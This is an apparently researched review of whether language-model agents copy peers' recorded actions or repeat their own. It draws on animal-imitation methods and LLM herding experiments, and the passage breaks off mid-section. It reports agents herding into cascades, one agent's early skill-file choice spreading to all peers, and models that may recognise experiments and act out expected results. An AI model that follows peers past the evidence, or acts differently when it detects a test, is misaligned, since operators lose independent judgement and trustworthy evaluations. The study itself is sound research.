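# Do language-model agents imitate the recorded actions of other agents, or stay consistent with their own?

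## What is a recorded action, and what would count as imitating it?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to make decisions and then carries out what the model writes, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a refund. Firms already use such agents in software engineering, customer service and insurance claims. An agent's input often includes a record, which is text that states what some agent did earlier, with or without the outcome. The earlier actor may have been the agent itself or a peer, meaning another agent, whether or not it runs on the same model.

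Agents that receive a record of actions often go on to do what it shows. Matching is a neutral term for this because it makes no claim about the cause. The agent may be copying a peer, staying consistent with its own past actions, adapting to a customer, or merely continuing a text that already contains certain words. Seeing that the new decision resembles the old ones is not enough to tell these causes apart. The difference matters in practice because one agent's mistake can spread through a whole group if agents copy their peers, whereas a mistake stays where it began, but may be hard to correct, if agents follow their own past actions.

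### How an agent's past reaches it

A language model will not recall a commitment it made a minute ago, such as approving a refund, unless someone puts the earlier text back into its input. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, which argues that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense, call the underlying models stateless, meaning that they store nothing from one exchange for use in the next.

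The surrounding program stores the agent's past actions and supplies them to the model in a loop. It first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, including the instructions, the customer's message, and whatever the agent has done so far. The model then writes an action, such as a request to look up an order. The program performs the lookup, appends the action and its result to the context, and calls the model again. At the tenth step, the context holds nine past actions, which the model receives as text in the same way it would receive nine actions by another agent.

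Perrier and Bennett consider this a weakness, because any persistence an agent seems to have depends on how someone curates, summarises or appends its old outputs, and a truncated or altered history can lose or reverse an earlier decision. The same dependence is useful for experiments. Anyone who controls the program can change one recorded action, keep the rest of the history fixed and rerun the next decision, which is impossible with a person's memory. This procedure is a history swap. A source swap keeps the recorded text fixed and changes only who is said to have acted.

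Perrier and Bennett describe two other properties of the models that make both procedures harder. The models are stochastic, so the same input can yield different outputs. A single approval is therefore very weak evidence, and experimenters need to measure the approval rate over many runs. The models are also sensitive to wording, so small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in behaviour. If the decision differs after "you" is changed to "Agent B", experimenters need to compare the result with that of an equally small rewording that keeps the actor the same.

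Records of past actions can enter a model's context in several ways, which give different evidence of who acted. Chat models receive text in labelled turns, and the clearest sign that the model itself took an action is that the action appears in one of its own earlier turns. This sign can be misleading, because a developer can put text in those turns that the model never produced, and the model has no separate memory to check it against. When the record is in a user message, the label shows only that a user sent it, and the model has to infer from the wording who took the actions. A user who pastes in last week's decisions may also be hinting at what they would like to see this week.

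A tool result is what an agent gets back from a query, such as a table of past refunds. Its label marks it as outside material, but the agent can see who issued each refund only if the table has a column for that. Shared files, in which several agents leave notes for one another, usually arrive as tool results too, and their authorship is the hardest to determine. If the entries are unsigned, an agent can't tell its own note from another agent's once the program has cleared the conversation in which it wrote the note.

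Position and wording can also conflict, as when a tool result contains the sentence "You approved this on Monday." In ordinary use, an agent tends to see its own actions in full, with the reasoning that led to them, but a peer's only as a line or two of summary. Comparing records as they naturally occur therefore mixes the effect of authorship with the effects of length, detail and how the record reached the agent.

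### One refund, several explanations

For example, a shop might promise refunds for 30 days after delivery and let its agent make exceptions for good reason. A customer asks for a refund on day 34 because her coat does not fit, and explains that she was travelling. The agent's context also contains a log of three earlier approvals, for requests made on days 33, 36 and 38, and the agent approves her refund.

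Suppose the agent approves this request in 50 of 100 runs without the log and in 80 of 100 with it. All 80 approvals match the record, but we need the record to explain only 30 of them.

The other 50 come from a stable disposition, a tendency the model has without any record, which makes its choices similar over time and across copies. If the same model made the three earlier decisions, they resemble the new one because the same disposition produced them all, without any copying. An observer in the field who finds a long run of approvals, and cannot test the model without the record, could easily mistake a lenient model for an imitative one.

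The 30 extra approvals could be explained in several ways. Imitation is matching that happens because the record shows another agent taking that action. On this account, the agent approves because a peer did. Self-consistency is matching that happens because the record shows the agent itself taking that action, so the agent approves because it approved before. (A copy of the same model counts as a peer, though the boundary between agents is debatable.) In this field, "self-consistency" is also the name of a decoding method in which a program samples several answers to one question and keeps the most common. Each answer is produced without the others in its context, so the method involves no record and no matching in the sense meant here.

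An agent that follows precedent treats the earlier decisions as a reason to decide a similar case the same way, much as a court does. Who made those decisions matters less than whether they had the authority to make them and whether the cases are alike. Day 34 is similar to days 33, 36 and 38, but if the customer had also spilled wine on the coat, the same log would be a much weaker precedent. The agent might also use the log as evidence of what the shop's policy allows, in which case following it is ordinary inference from other people's choices.

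A token-context effect requires none of this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the tokens before it. If "approved" has followed three requests, it may be more likely to follow a fourth because the word is already in the context, regardless of who is supposed to have acted.

Personalisation, finally, means fitting behaviour to a user, profile or assigned persona inferred from the context. For example, an agent infers from three late refunds that a shop is easy-going, then chooses the action it predicts such a shop would prefer.

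Each account, in its pure form, predicts how the approval rate changes with the log. The table gives the direction of each predicted change, relative to the rate without a log.

| Explanation | Log names the agent itself | Log names a peer | Log names nobody | Log shows three denials instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No change | Rise | Little or no rise | Fall, if the log names a peer |
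| Self-consistency | Rise | No change | Little or no rise | Fall, if the log names the agent itself |
| Precedent | Rise | Rise, if the peer had authority to decide | Rise, if the log looks official | Fall, as long as the cases are alike |
| Token-context effect | Rise | Same rise | Same rise | Fall, whoever the log names |
| Personalisation | Rise | Rise, if the peer served the same shop | Rise, if the log plainly concerns this shop | Fall, since the shop now looks strict |
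| Stable disposition | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A source swap, which changes the name in the log, is mainly useful for separating imitation from self-consistency. It does little to separate precedent, a token-context effect and personalisation from one another, since all three can occur whatever name the log contains. To separate those, the experimenter has to make the new request unlike the old ones or take the log from a different shop. The denials are the clearest check on a stable disposition, because a model that was always going to approve will keep approving after seeing them.

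The accounts can also be true together. In *Social Learning in Animals*, Heyes (1994) describes the same difficulty in studies of rats, pigeons and monkeys. Researchers sorted cases of what she calls matching behaviour by the role the demonstrator (the animal being watched) had played, but they could not observe that role directly, and one action could play several roles at once. Most of the studies had not varied anything that would distinguish the roles, so researchers could rarely be certain which kind of learning had occurred.

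### Action, result or object

This report has not yet defined "doing what the record shows", and more than a century of research on animals and children shows how vague the phrase is. According to *Imitation* (Heyes, 2024), the sociologist Gabriel Tarde and the psychologist James Mark Baldwin used "imitation" around 1900 for any influence of one mind on another, and the ethologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan was already objecting to such broad use. Most researchers now say that an observer imitates only when watching a demonstrator causes the observer to move the same parts of the body in a similar way.

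Heyes describes a father who picks up a toy block in his fist while his daughter watches. She then picks up a block. If she uses her fingertips, she is probably not imitating him, even though she also ends up holding a block. If she uses her fist, she may be imitating him, provided that watching him caused her to use it and that a fist isn't the only practical way to hold the block.

There are two main ways the daughter could end up with a block without imitating. One is emulation, which *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2010) describes as copying results: the observer notices the change in the world and brings it about by any available means. The paper also distinguishes a third kind of information, the demonstrator's goal, which an observer may grasp without retaining any detail of the movement. The other way is stimulus enhancement,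 in which the father's handling of the block makes blocks interesting and the child does the rest herself. In an example from Heyes's 1994 review, thirsty rats could get water by pressing a lever. Rats that had watched another rat press it learned faster, probably because the demonstrator had drawn them to the lever and they then learned what to do with it by getting water.

The same distinctions apply to the refund agent. Suppose the log shows an earlier agent calling the refund command, entering "goodwill" as the reason and sending the customer a short apology. A new agent that goes through the same steps has matched the action, while one that gets the customer her money back by cancelling the original charge has matched the result. If the new agent learns from the log only that a "goodwill" code exists, then reads up on the code and uses it because it fits the case, the log has drawn its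 attention to the code, just as the demonstrator rat drew attention to the lever.

When a record includes outcomes, an agent can learn from it without matching the recorded action. In a 1959 experiment that Heyes describes, rhesus monkeys watched another monkey move one of two objects, which sometimes had food under it. The watchers tended to choose the same object if there was food and the other object if there was none, so they learned from the demonstration in both cases but matched it only in the first. Similarly, if a refund log shows that all three approved refunds were fraudulent, an agent that learns from results should tend to refuse the next one, whereas an agent that copies only actions would keep approving.

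It is tempting to suppose that the finer sorts of matching require some understanding of the other party. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, built simulated learners that had none. These were reinforcement learners, not language models; they searched a grid of 100 squares for rewards, at first alongside a trained expert and then alone. One kind copied at the point of choice. Its probability of taking an action was a blend,

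π = (1 − ω) · π(own) + ω · π(social),

where π(own) comes from the learner's own experience, π(social) always picks the step that brings it nearest to the expert, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the expert counts. The other kind left the choice alone and changed the values behind it. Whenever the expert took action *a* in state *s*, the learner added a bonus κ to its own estimate of what that action was worth there:

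Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ.

While the expert was present, the learners that absorbed values and those that copied choices both outperformed every solitary learner. After the expert left, the performance of those that had absorbed values held steady. Among those that had copied choices, the ones with no internal map of the grid fell below their solitary counterparts, while the ones with a map replanned and outperformed all the other learners. No learner tried to infer the expert's goals.

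That is a reason not to read too much into good matching, but the test does not transfer well to language models. It depends on seeing what remains after the record is removed, and in a stateless model nothing remains.

Language models also differ from animals in how easily they can copy an action's form. Much of the scientific interest in imitation comes from the correspondence problem, which is the difficulty of matching an action one observes with an action of one's own. A child who sees a frown has to produce one without seeing her own face. Copying a sound is easier because she can hear her own attempts and compare. A language model barely faces this problem, since the recorded action and the action it is about to take are both strings of tokens. Faithful copying of form, which counts as an achievement in a marmoset, is therefore little evidence of sophistication in a language model.

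Nor does it settle anything that language models learn by predicting human text, which Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, call arguably a form of imitative learning. That is a claim about training. A model that acquired all its habits by imitating people could still be approving this refund because of its own earlier decisions, or because of the shop's policy. (Hillier and colleagues also draw the line between emulation and imitation elsewhere, reserving "true imitation" for learners that model the intent behind an action, so the terms need checking from paper to paper.)

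### The two-action test

The standard way to detect imitation is to show two groups of observers different actions that produce the same result, then check whether each group favours the action it saw. Zentall and colleagues did this in *True Imitative Learning in Pigeons*, where a bird could push down a treadle to get food by either pecking it or stepping on it. Observers tended to use the part of the body they had seen used. Interest in the treadle or the presence of another pigeon might explain why they used the treadle, but not why they tended to use it in the way they had seen.

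In *Spontaneous Emergence, Imitation and Spread of Alternative Foraging Techniques*, van de Waal and Whiten (2012) applied the method to whole groups of vervet monkeys, using a lidded canister with food inside. Most vervets open such a canister with their mouths. In the one group whose demonstrator used her hands, 7 of 12 monkeys tried the lid by hand at their first attempt, compared with 1 of 39 in the other three groups. Since vervets routinely use their hands on food, a sceptic could say that these monkeys learned only where to apply an old skill, which is sometimes called contextual imitation. The same objection applies to the refund agent, because it could already approve refunds before it saw the log.

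Voelkl and Huber (2007), in *Imitation as Faithful Copying of a Novel Technique in Marmoset Monkeys*, tested the harder case by filming the head movements of marmosets that had watched one animal open a canister in an unusual way. A statistical classifier, built to distinguish that animal's movements from those of marmosets that had never seen it, matched 13 of the observers' 14 movements to the demonstrator's style. The equivalent in a refund log would be a pointless habit, such as rounding every refund up to the next whole pound. Nothing in the task calls for rounding up, so if the new agent starts doing it, it has taken the form of the action from the record.

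The two-action test is easy to get wrong. Tennie and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which chimpanzees saw a stick used either to lever a block upwards or to push it through a hole. The two methods moved the block differently, so an ape that cared only about what happened to the block would have looked like an imitator. They suggest calling such designs "two-actions/two-results". The fourth column of predictions in the refund table has the same flaw. Turning approvals into denials changes both the decision and whether the customer gets her money, so we cannot tell which of the two the agent is following. In a proper two-action version, the logs for both groups of runs would show customers getting their money back, through the refund command in one log and a cancelled charge in the other.

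*Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar* added a second object. Birds watched a demonstrator remove one of two coloured stoppers, either of which could be pulled up or pushed down. The observers removed both stoppers in the direction they had seen, so they applied the action even to the stopper the demonstrator had not touched. A similar test could give the refund agent two equivalent payment tools, each of which accepts either an order number or an email address. If the agent preferred the tool used in the log, that would suggest the log had drawn its attention to that tool. It would be evidence of imitating the action if the agent tended to identify the customer the same way as in the log, whichever tool it used.

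The long dispute over whether newborns imitate shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial gestures. Heyes reports that a later study followed 100 newborns across four ages, used each gesture as the control for the others, and found no imitation. Similar claims about newborn monkeys had rested on comparing a face putting out its tongue with a rotating disc, so the infants may simply have reacted more to faces. The effect disappeared when the comparison was a different facial gesture. Critics object to the methods of the study of 100 newborns, and the absence of imitation is hard to prove. Still, comparing a log of approvals with no log at all has the same flaw as using the rotating disc, because any text about refunds might make the agent more likely to grant one.

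Even a perfect two-action test has a problem in text that it doesn't have with pigeons, because the record of an action can contain the words needed to perform it. A model that reads "cancelled the charge" already has in its context the words it would need to write to cancel a charge. If it then cancels one, a token-context effect, in which words already in the context become more likely to be written again, explains the choice as well as imitation does.

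### The ghost control

A control that keeps the result but removes the actor might close that gap. In this "ghost control", the block rises with nobody holding it, or the door of the box slides open by itself. If observers do as well after the ghost control as after watching a live demonstrator, they did not need to see the action. Heyes rates the method below the two-action test, and its results with chimpanzees show why one might. The claim that chimpanzees mostly emulate had rested largely on how poorly they copied compared with humans, and Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues (2008) set out to test it directly in *Observational learning in chimpanzees and children studied through 'ghost' conditions*. In 2010, Tennie and colleagues reviewed the three ghost experiments with chimpanzees published by then. In one, the animals learned from neither the ghost nor the live demonstrator, in another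 only from the live demonstrator, and in the third from both, though more strongly from the live one.

Tennie and colleagues suspected that ghost displays removed too much, because the observer has no demonstrator whose goals it could infer and often no other animal in the room. Their experiment kept a living demonstrator but made the demonstrated action impossible for some observers to copy. A peanut lay at the bottom of a narrow tube, and a chimpanzee could get it by spitting in enough water to float it to the top. Some chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee do this. Others watched a person pour in water from a bottle, which they could not copy because they had no bottle. Both demonstrations raised success, and there was no difference between them, so seeing the spitting itself had no detectable added benefit. An experimenter could similarly block an action for the refund agent by removing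 the command that appears in the log. If the agent finds another way to pay the customer, it cannot have copied the command.

A ghost control keeps the result of an action but removes the agent who performed it. In text, this can be done by rewriting "Agent B refunded order 1182 in full" as "Order 1182: refunded in full", which keeps the key word "refunded". If a model is imitating Agent B, the second version should influence it less than the first, whereas a token-context effect should be about equally strong for both, apart from any difference caused by the small change in wording.

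Readers of a recorded action may attribute it to an agent even when they are told that a machine produced it. *The Ghosts in the Computer* (Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford, 2011) reports what is probably the closest experiment to a source swap in this literature. Four-year-olds watched a computer flash a border around each of three pictures in turn, then had to touch the pictures in the same order. Beforehand, an adult read them a script that described the computer as a living agent or as a machine, or told them only to watch it. The scripts made no significant difference. Between 43 and 50 per cent of the children got the order right on the first try, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. But when asked afterwards, children in all the groups attributed agency to the computer, including those who had been told it was a machine. The scripts had not produced the intended difference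 in belief, so the similar scores are weak evidence about whether that belief matters.

An earlier pilot had seemed to show that children's beliefs about a computer affect whether they learn from it. Children learned from the computer when told that it was alive and "like you and me", but not when told that it was just a machine. However, the second group had also been told that it didn't matter what the machine did, which gave them a reason to stop watching. Comparing a log attributed to a colleague with one attributed to "an outdated test script" would repeat that mistake, because it changes how reliable the decisions seem as well as who made them.

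Practice mattered too. A new group of four-year-olds with no prior training on the touch-screen task learned nothing from the computer, though they still attributed agency to it. Others with equally little practice did learn from a human demonstrator. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that macaques, by contrast, learned without a live partner by watching a computer's choices when those choices were tied to the monkeys' own rewards.

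A refund log is at least as likely as a flashing screen to suggest that someone was behind it, because someone has to issue a refund. An experimenter who deletes the name therefore still has to find out who the model assumes acted. It is safer to ask after the decision, as Subiaul and colleagues did with the children, because a question about authorship asked beforehand would also become part of the context for that decision.

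## Do agents change their choices after seeing what other agents did?

Language-model agents often change their choices after reading what other agents chose, and in some experiments they do so more than people do. Imitation is harder to show, because another agent's choice can be good evidence about which option is better. An agent that only weighed evidence would therefore often follow its peers too.

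### When following others is sound inference

Suppose half of a shop's disputed refund claims are fraudulent, and several agents vote in turn on the same claim. Each agent runs its own fraud check, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and can see how earlier agents voted but not what their checks found. Two agents have voted to approve, and the third agent's own check says the claim is fraudulent.

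The odds that the claim is genuine start at 1 to 1. A check that says "genuine" multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, because that result comes up for 70 per cent of genuine claims and 30 per cent of fraudulent ones. A check that says "fraudulent" multiplies them by 0.3/0.7. If each earlier approval came from a check that said "genuine", the odds facing the third agent are

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 7 / 3,

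or 7 to 3 for approval. The claim is 70 per cent likely to be genuine, so the agent should approve it despite its own check. (This assumes that the second agent would have gone by its own check if that had contradicted the first approval. If it would have tossed a coin instead, its approval is weaker evidence and the odds drop to 17 to 13, which still favours approval.)

The fourth agent can work out that the third would have approved whatever the result of its own check, so it learns nothing new from the third approval. Even if its own check comes back "fraudulent", it faces the same odds of 7 to 3 and approves as well, and so does every agent after it. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch gave formal accounts of it in 1992. A hundred approvals can depend on just two checks, and when the first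 two checks agree, both are wrong about 16 per cent of the time.

The third agent's approval matches the record, and the agent would not have approved without the record. But the odds would have been the same if the log had listed the two check results without the votes. To show imitation, a researcher would need to find that agents follow the votes more than they follow a list of the evidence behind them.

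### Copying in a search game

The same problem affects attempts to measure how much agents copy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 agents searched a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each square had a hidden payoff of up to 100, and every agent tried to maximise its total payoff. Before each pick, an agent read its own past picks and payoffs and those of three neighbours. The agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The game and the figures for people come from a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts.

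A pick counted as copying if it was within three squares of any neighbour's pick in the previous round. He and colleagues also measured how strongly agents' copying rates correlated with their payoffs, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Searcher | Picks that counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
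| Language model told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 |
| Two optimisers without a language model | 74% and 75% | 0.87 to 0.90 |

The default model copied far more than people did, but only two or three percentage points more than the optimisers in the last row, which cannot imitate anyone. The optimisers are standard search programs. Each fits a statistical surface to all its own and its neighbours' payoffs so far, then picks the most promising square, regardless of who found it. Three-quarters of their picks still counted as copying. A high copying rate therefore shows that a group is searching in the same places, but we need other evidence to explain why.

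The measure also can't distinguish copying a neighbour from staying put. Under the default prompt, agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 opening picks. An agent that stayed near the centre in round two therefore counted as copying its neighbours, although its pick was just as close to its own previous one. By round 15, agents were two or three squares apart on average, so almost any agent that stayed where it was would have counted as copying. An agent that picked squares at random scored under 1 per cent, but that is a poor baseline for a group whose members have all gathered in one spot.

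He and colleagues interpret the model's weak correlation as a sign that it copied positions without much regard to payoff. That may be right, since an agent guided by evidence should copy successful neighbours more than unsuccessful ones. But success can also produce copying. Once the optimisers find the maximum payoff, they stay on that square, and if their neighbours are on it too, they count as copying in every remaining round. Some of their high correlation must therefore come from groups that had already found the maximum. It would be more informative to check, for each pick, whether an agent was more likely to move to a neighbour's square when the neighbour had earned more than the agent's own best.

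Telling agents to choose their first square at random raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, even though agents also copied more. Agents that had started in different places had more discoveries to share. This suggests that copying wasn't the main limit on the default model's payoff.

### Why watching peers did not pay

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied the same trade-off in a simpler setting, a 25-armed bandit, which is like a row of 25 slot machines, each with its own average payout that the players don't know. Ten agents played for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at one peer's most recent pull and its payout, and then had to pull an arm itself. Deliberating, looking and pulling shared a limit of 4,096 tokens per round. Other groups of ten played without the option to look.

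Jha and colleagues first checked that peers' choices were useful to watch by running an algorithm that favours arms with high estimated payouts and gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. A version that could also learn from peers earned about 26 more points over the 100 rounds than the solo version. The three language models showed no such gain. Being able to watch peers changed total reward by +1.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B, +4.0 per cent for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. In comparisons between groups that had spent the same number of tokens, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

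Copying hurt the group even though it was usually sound for the agent that did it, as following the two approvals was for the third refund agent. In 93.2 per cent of comparable pulls by GPT-OSS-20B agents, the copied arm had a higher average payout than the best arm the agent had found alone. But once agents could see peers pulling good arms, they crowded onto those arms and stopped trying the rest, so nobody found the better ones. Qwen agents also sometimes used up their tokens deciding whether and whom to watch, and pulled an arm in only 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent when they played alone.

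Jha and colleagues then tried to fix both faults. They reserved half of each allowance for the pull, which raised Qwen's completion rate by almost 20 percentage points. Separately, they blocked watching on a random 15 per cent of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen, if one remained. Both measures had the immediate effect they were meant to have, but neither made groups that could watch peers reliably better than solo groups given the same treatment. Jha and colleagues conclude that the models are also bad at weighing peers' discoveries against their own. That is a reasonable guess at the remaining fault, but they did not measure the weighing directly.

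They also let groups of five agents write and revise skill files, procedures that an agent reads before doing a task. Agents could revise their own file or take a peer's, along with its score. Groups running on GPT-OSS-120B looked at peers in 36 per cent of rounds, and by the end all five agents' files usually descended from one early revision. Solo groups kept almost five separate lines of descent. Copying saved tokens but gave no clear advantage in accuracy at equal cost. Through copying, one agent's early choice can end up in every other agent's instructions.

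All these agents could see how well their peers had done, so they could have copied an arm, a square or a file because of its score. They might have made the same choices if the scores had come from a table that didn't mention other agents.

### Popularity without payoffs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment without the scores. It adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs from parallel online markets, some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. In the new version, each agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

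Each of 13 models had 17 separate "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices. In the other 16, which had 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these 16 worlds listed the song titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the counts pulled a world away from independent judgement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

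D = Σ p(i) · log [ p(i) / p₀(i) ],

where p(i) is song *i*'s share of all recommendations in a world with counts and p₀(i) is its share in the world without them. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. Averaged over the models, it was about nine times the human figure when titles came in random order and four times when popular songs came first. The models varied widely. With popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as far.

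Unlike the search game, this design rules out both fixed tastes and self-consistency as explanations. When agents could see counts, eight worlds with the same model and songs produced charts that differed much more than those from random halves of the independent world, which were nearly the same. Fixed tastes would have made the eight charts nearly the same too. In all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did when popular songs came first. Self-consistency cannot explain the effect because each agent took only one turn and had no past actions to repeat.

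The early accidents also tended to last among the models. In 15 of the 16 human worlds that displayed counts, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The models showed almost no such recovery on average when popular songs came first. This comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The differences among the models' own worlds do not depend on the comparison with people.

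These results do not show why the counts mattered. Following the counts is partly sensible, because an agent that has to choose four songs from 48 titles knows very little about them, and the counts come from agents that had read the lyrics. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 titles instead of four, the charts stayed closer to the independent one and differed less between worlds. This fits the idea that agents relied on counts because they could inspect so few songs. However, a model may also favour large numbers whatever they mean. Presenting the same figures as catalogue numbers would help to separate these possibilities.

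### Evidence or approval

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group: people think the others may know something (informational influence), or they want to win approval or avoid standing out (normative influence). It's unclear what approval would mean for a language model, but training could have given it a habit of agreeing with others more than the evidence supports. To detect such a habit, an experimenter has to know how strong the evidence is.

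*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes an experiment that fixes this strength in advance, much like the refund example. Nine models chose between two equally likely options in medical, legal and investment tasks. Each model received one private clue and the decisions of one to three human or AI advisers, and the prompt stated how often each source was right. In the investment task, each source was right 70 per cent of the time, so if two analysts both contradicted the private clue, their option was 70 per cent likely to be correct.

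In investment cases where the better option was 70 per cent likely, the models chose it 85 per cent of the time on average. When further agreement raised the probability to 84 or 93 per cent, they always chose it. Both this rate and their stated confidence rose with the evidence, as informational influence predicts, though their confidence stayed below the true probability.

The experiment also estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight a perfect reasoner would give. In the medical and investment tasks, they gave every source too little. In the legal task, where sources were right only 55 per cent of the time, they gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and the private clue a weight of 0.81. The paper calls this "normative-like". If the weights multiply the logarithm of the odds, as is usual in this calculation, the excess is small, because the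 models treated an adviser who was right 55 per cent of the time as if the figure were about 58 per cent. Only the legal task used the 55 per cent figure, so the extra weight could reflect the subject rather than the uncertainty. Perhaps the models assumed that experienced lawyers are right more often than the prompt stated, which would be a mistake about evidence rather than conformity.

A market is a sharper test, because the right response to other people's choices can be to ignore them. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and each trader has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Two traders have bought, and the price, which reflects what their purchases reveal, is now about 84. A third trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 70, by the same calculation that made the refund claim 70 per cent likely to be genuine. This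 trader should therefore sell, and can ignore the earlier purchases because the price already reflects what they revealed.

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave this task and a variant of it to three models from 2024, following an experiment on 32 finance professionals. Depending on the version, the models acted on their own signal in 56 to 92 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. The models disregarded their signal in at most 5 per cent of decisions, compared with about 20 per cent for the professionals, and when the models did so, they traded against the crowd. These results are evidence against a general tendency to conform.

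The models also reasoned imperfectly. In a variant where the price responded slowly to trades, joining the crowd could be profitable, yet the models still did not join it. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual colour meanings, so that red stood for good news and green for bad, the models made very few sensible choices. Their apparent independence therefore relied partly on familiar word associations. Hansen and Lee describe the draft as preliminary.

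Most laboratory studies of conformity do not state how reliable anyone is. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a line reporting what another agent thought. The model changed its answer 3 per cent of the time when the other agent agreed with it, 48 per cent when the other agent gave the answer the model had rated second most likely, and 29 per cent when the other agent gave the answer the model had rated least likely.

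Much of this change seems to come from the model using peers' answers as evidence about which answer is correct. The model changed its answer most often when it had been unsure and the peer's answer was one it already found plausible. When peers gave the model's second-choice answer, it changed 58 per cent of its answers on a set of very hard science questions and 9 per cent on an easier set. Cho and colleagues also told agents "Please be agreeable" or "Please be stubborn", and neither instruction altered the rate of change on factual questions. If the changes came from a tendency to agree, those instructions would probably have affected the rate, unless the model ignored them.

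But careful weighing of evidence does not explain all the results. The model changed its answer more often when the prompt listed dissenting peers before agreeing ones, even though the peers and their answers were the same. Cho and colleagues also counted any change of answer as herding, even a change to an answer that no peer had given, so an agent that only became less sure of itself and switched to such an answer would be counted.

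### Models that recognise the experiment

Language models in all these experiments may also produce the famous conformity result because they recognise the set-up, since their training data describes the classic studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers, tested whether six recent models could identify what an experiment was about from the agents' instructions alone. They were right in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, and in about 84 per cent for studies of conformity and peer influence.

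A model that can name an experiment when asked may not have used that knowledge while taking part in it. The audit's best evidence on this point comes from an experiment about friendships among three agents, based on a theory that friends of friends should be friends. Hiding the cues that revealed the theory reduced the share of outcomes that fitted it by 26 percentage points. However, those cues were statements of who liked whom, so the drop may have occurred because the agents had less information, not because they failed to recognize the theory.

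Some evidence suggests that recognition is not the main cause of herding. In the audit, newer models recognised experiments more often than older ones had in a smaller pilot. If recognition led models to act out the expected result, more capable models should herd more. But in the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general index of capability herded less, as their charts diverged less from independent judgement. This evidence is not conclusive, because a capable model might recognise the experiment and deliberately avoid following the crowd.

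*The PIMMUR Principles* also redesigned the study by Cho and colleagues, using the same model and two of the same question sets, with 2,152 questions in all. Instead of reading a line such as "Agent A thinks the answer is B", the tested agent held a four-turn conversation with peers instructed to favour a particular answer, and had to infer their views from it. The paper reports that herding became much weaker and in some configurations disappeared.

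The summary figure, an odds ratio of 1.54, suggests a more modest change. It presumably means that the odds of changing an answer were 1.54 times as high in the original design as in the new one. The rates that Cho and colleagues found with second-choice answers average about 20 per cent over these two sets of questions. An odds ratio of 1.54 would lower that to about 14 per cent, so most of the effect would remain. However, the regression described in the methods could not have produced a comparison between the designs, because it includes the agent's confidence and the social pressure on it but has no term for which design was used.

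Even a reliable drop in herding would be hard to attribute to agents not recognising the experiment, since the redesign changed several things at once. Agents had to infer their peers' opinion instead of being told their answers. An inferred opinion is weaker evidence, so an agent that only weighed evidence would follow it less. The new measure also counted a change only if the agent moved to the answer its peers favoured, whereas Cho and colleagues counted every change. If each design is scored in its own way, the new one would show less herding even if the agents behaved identically. A cleaner test would keep the reported answers and the scoring the same and vary only how much the prompt resembles a famous experiment.

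The tested agent may also have followed its peers less in the conversation because it was staying consistent with its own earlier statements. In the original design, the model read a peer's answer and chose again. In the new one, the agent took turns in a discussion, so by the time it made its final choice, its context could contain its own defence of its first answer.

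## Do agents repeat their own recorded actions?

Language-model agents repeat their own recorded actions, and in several models, editing a single recorded decision can change the next one. Most of the repetition an observer would notice is much weaker evidence that earlier actions influence later ones, because a stable disposition, such as general leniency, can also produce it.

### Repetition without influence

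Suppose a shop runs many refund agents. Half are lenient and have a 90 per cent chance of approving each disputed claim, while the other half are strict and have a 10 per cent chance. An agent's past decisions don't affect its later ones.

Someone who goes through the logs, picks out every approval and looks at the same agent's next decision will find another approval 82 per cent of the time. Nine in ten of the approvals came from lenient agents, which approve the next claim 90 per cent of the time. The rest came from strict agents, which approve it 10 per cent of the time:

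0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

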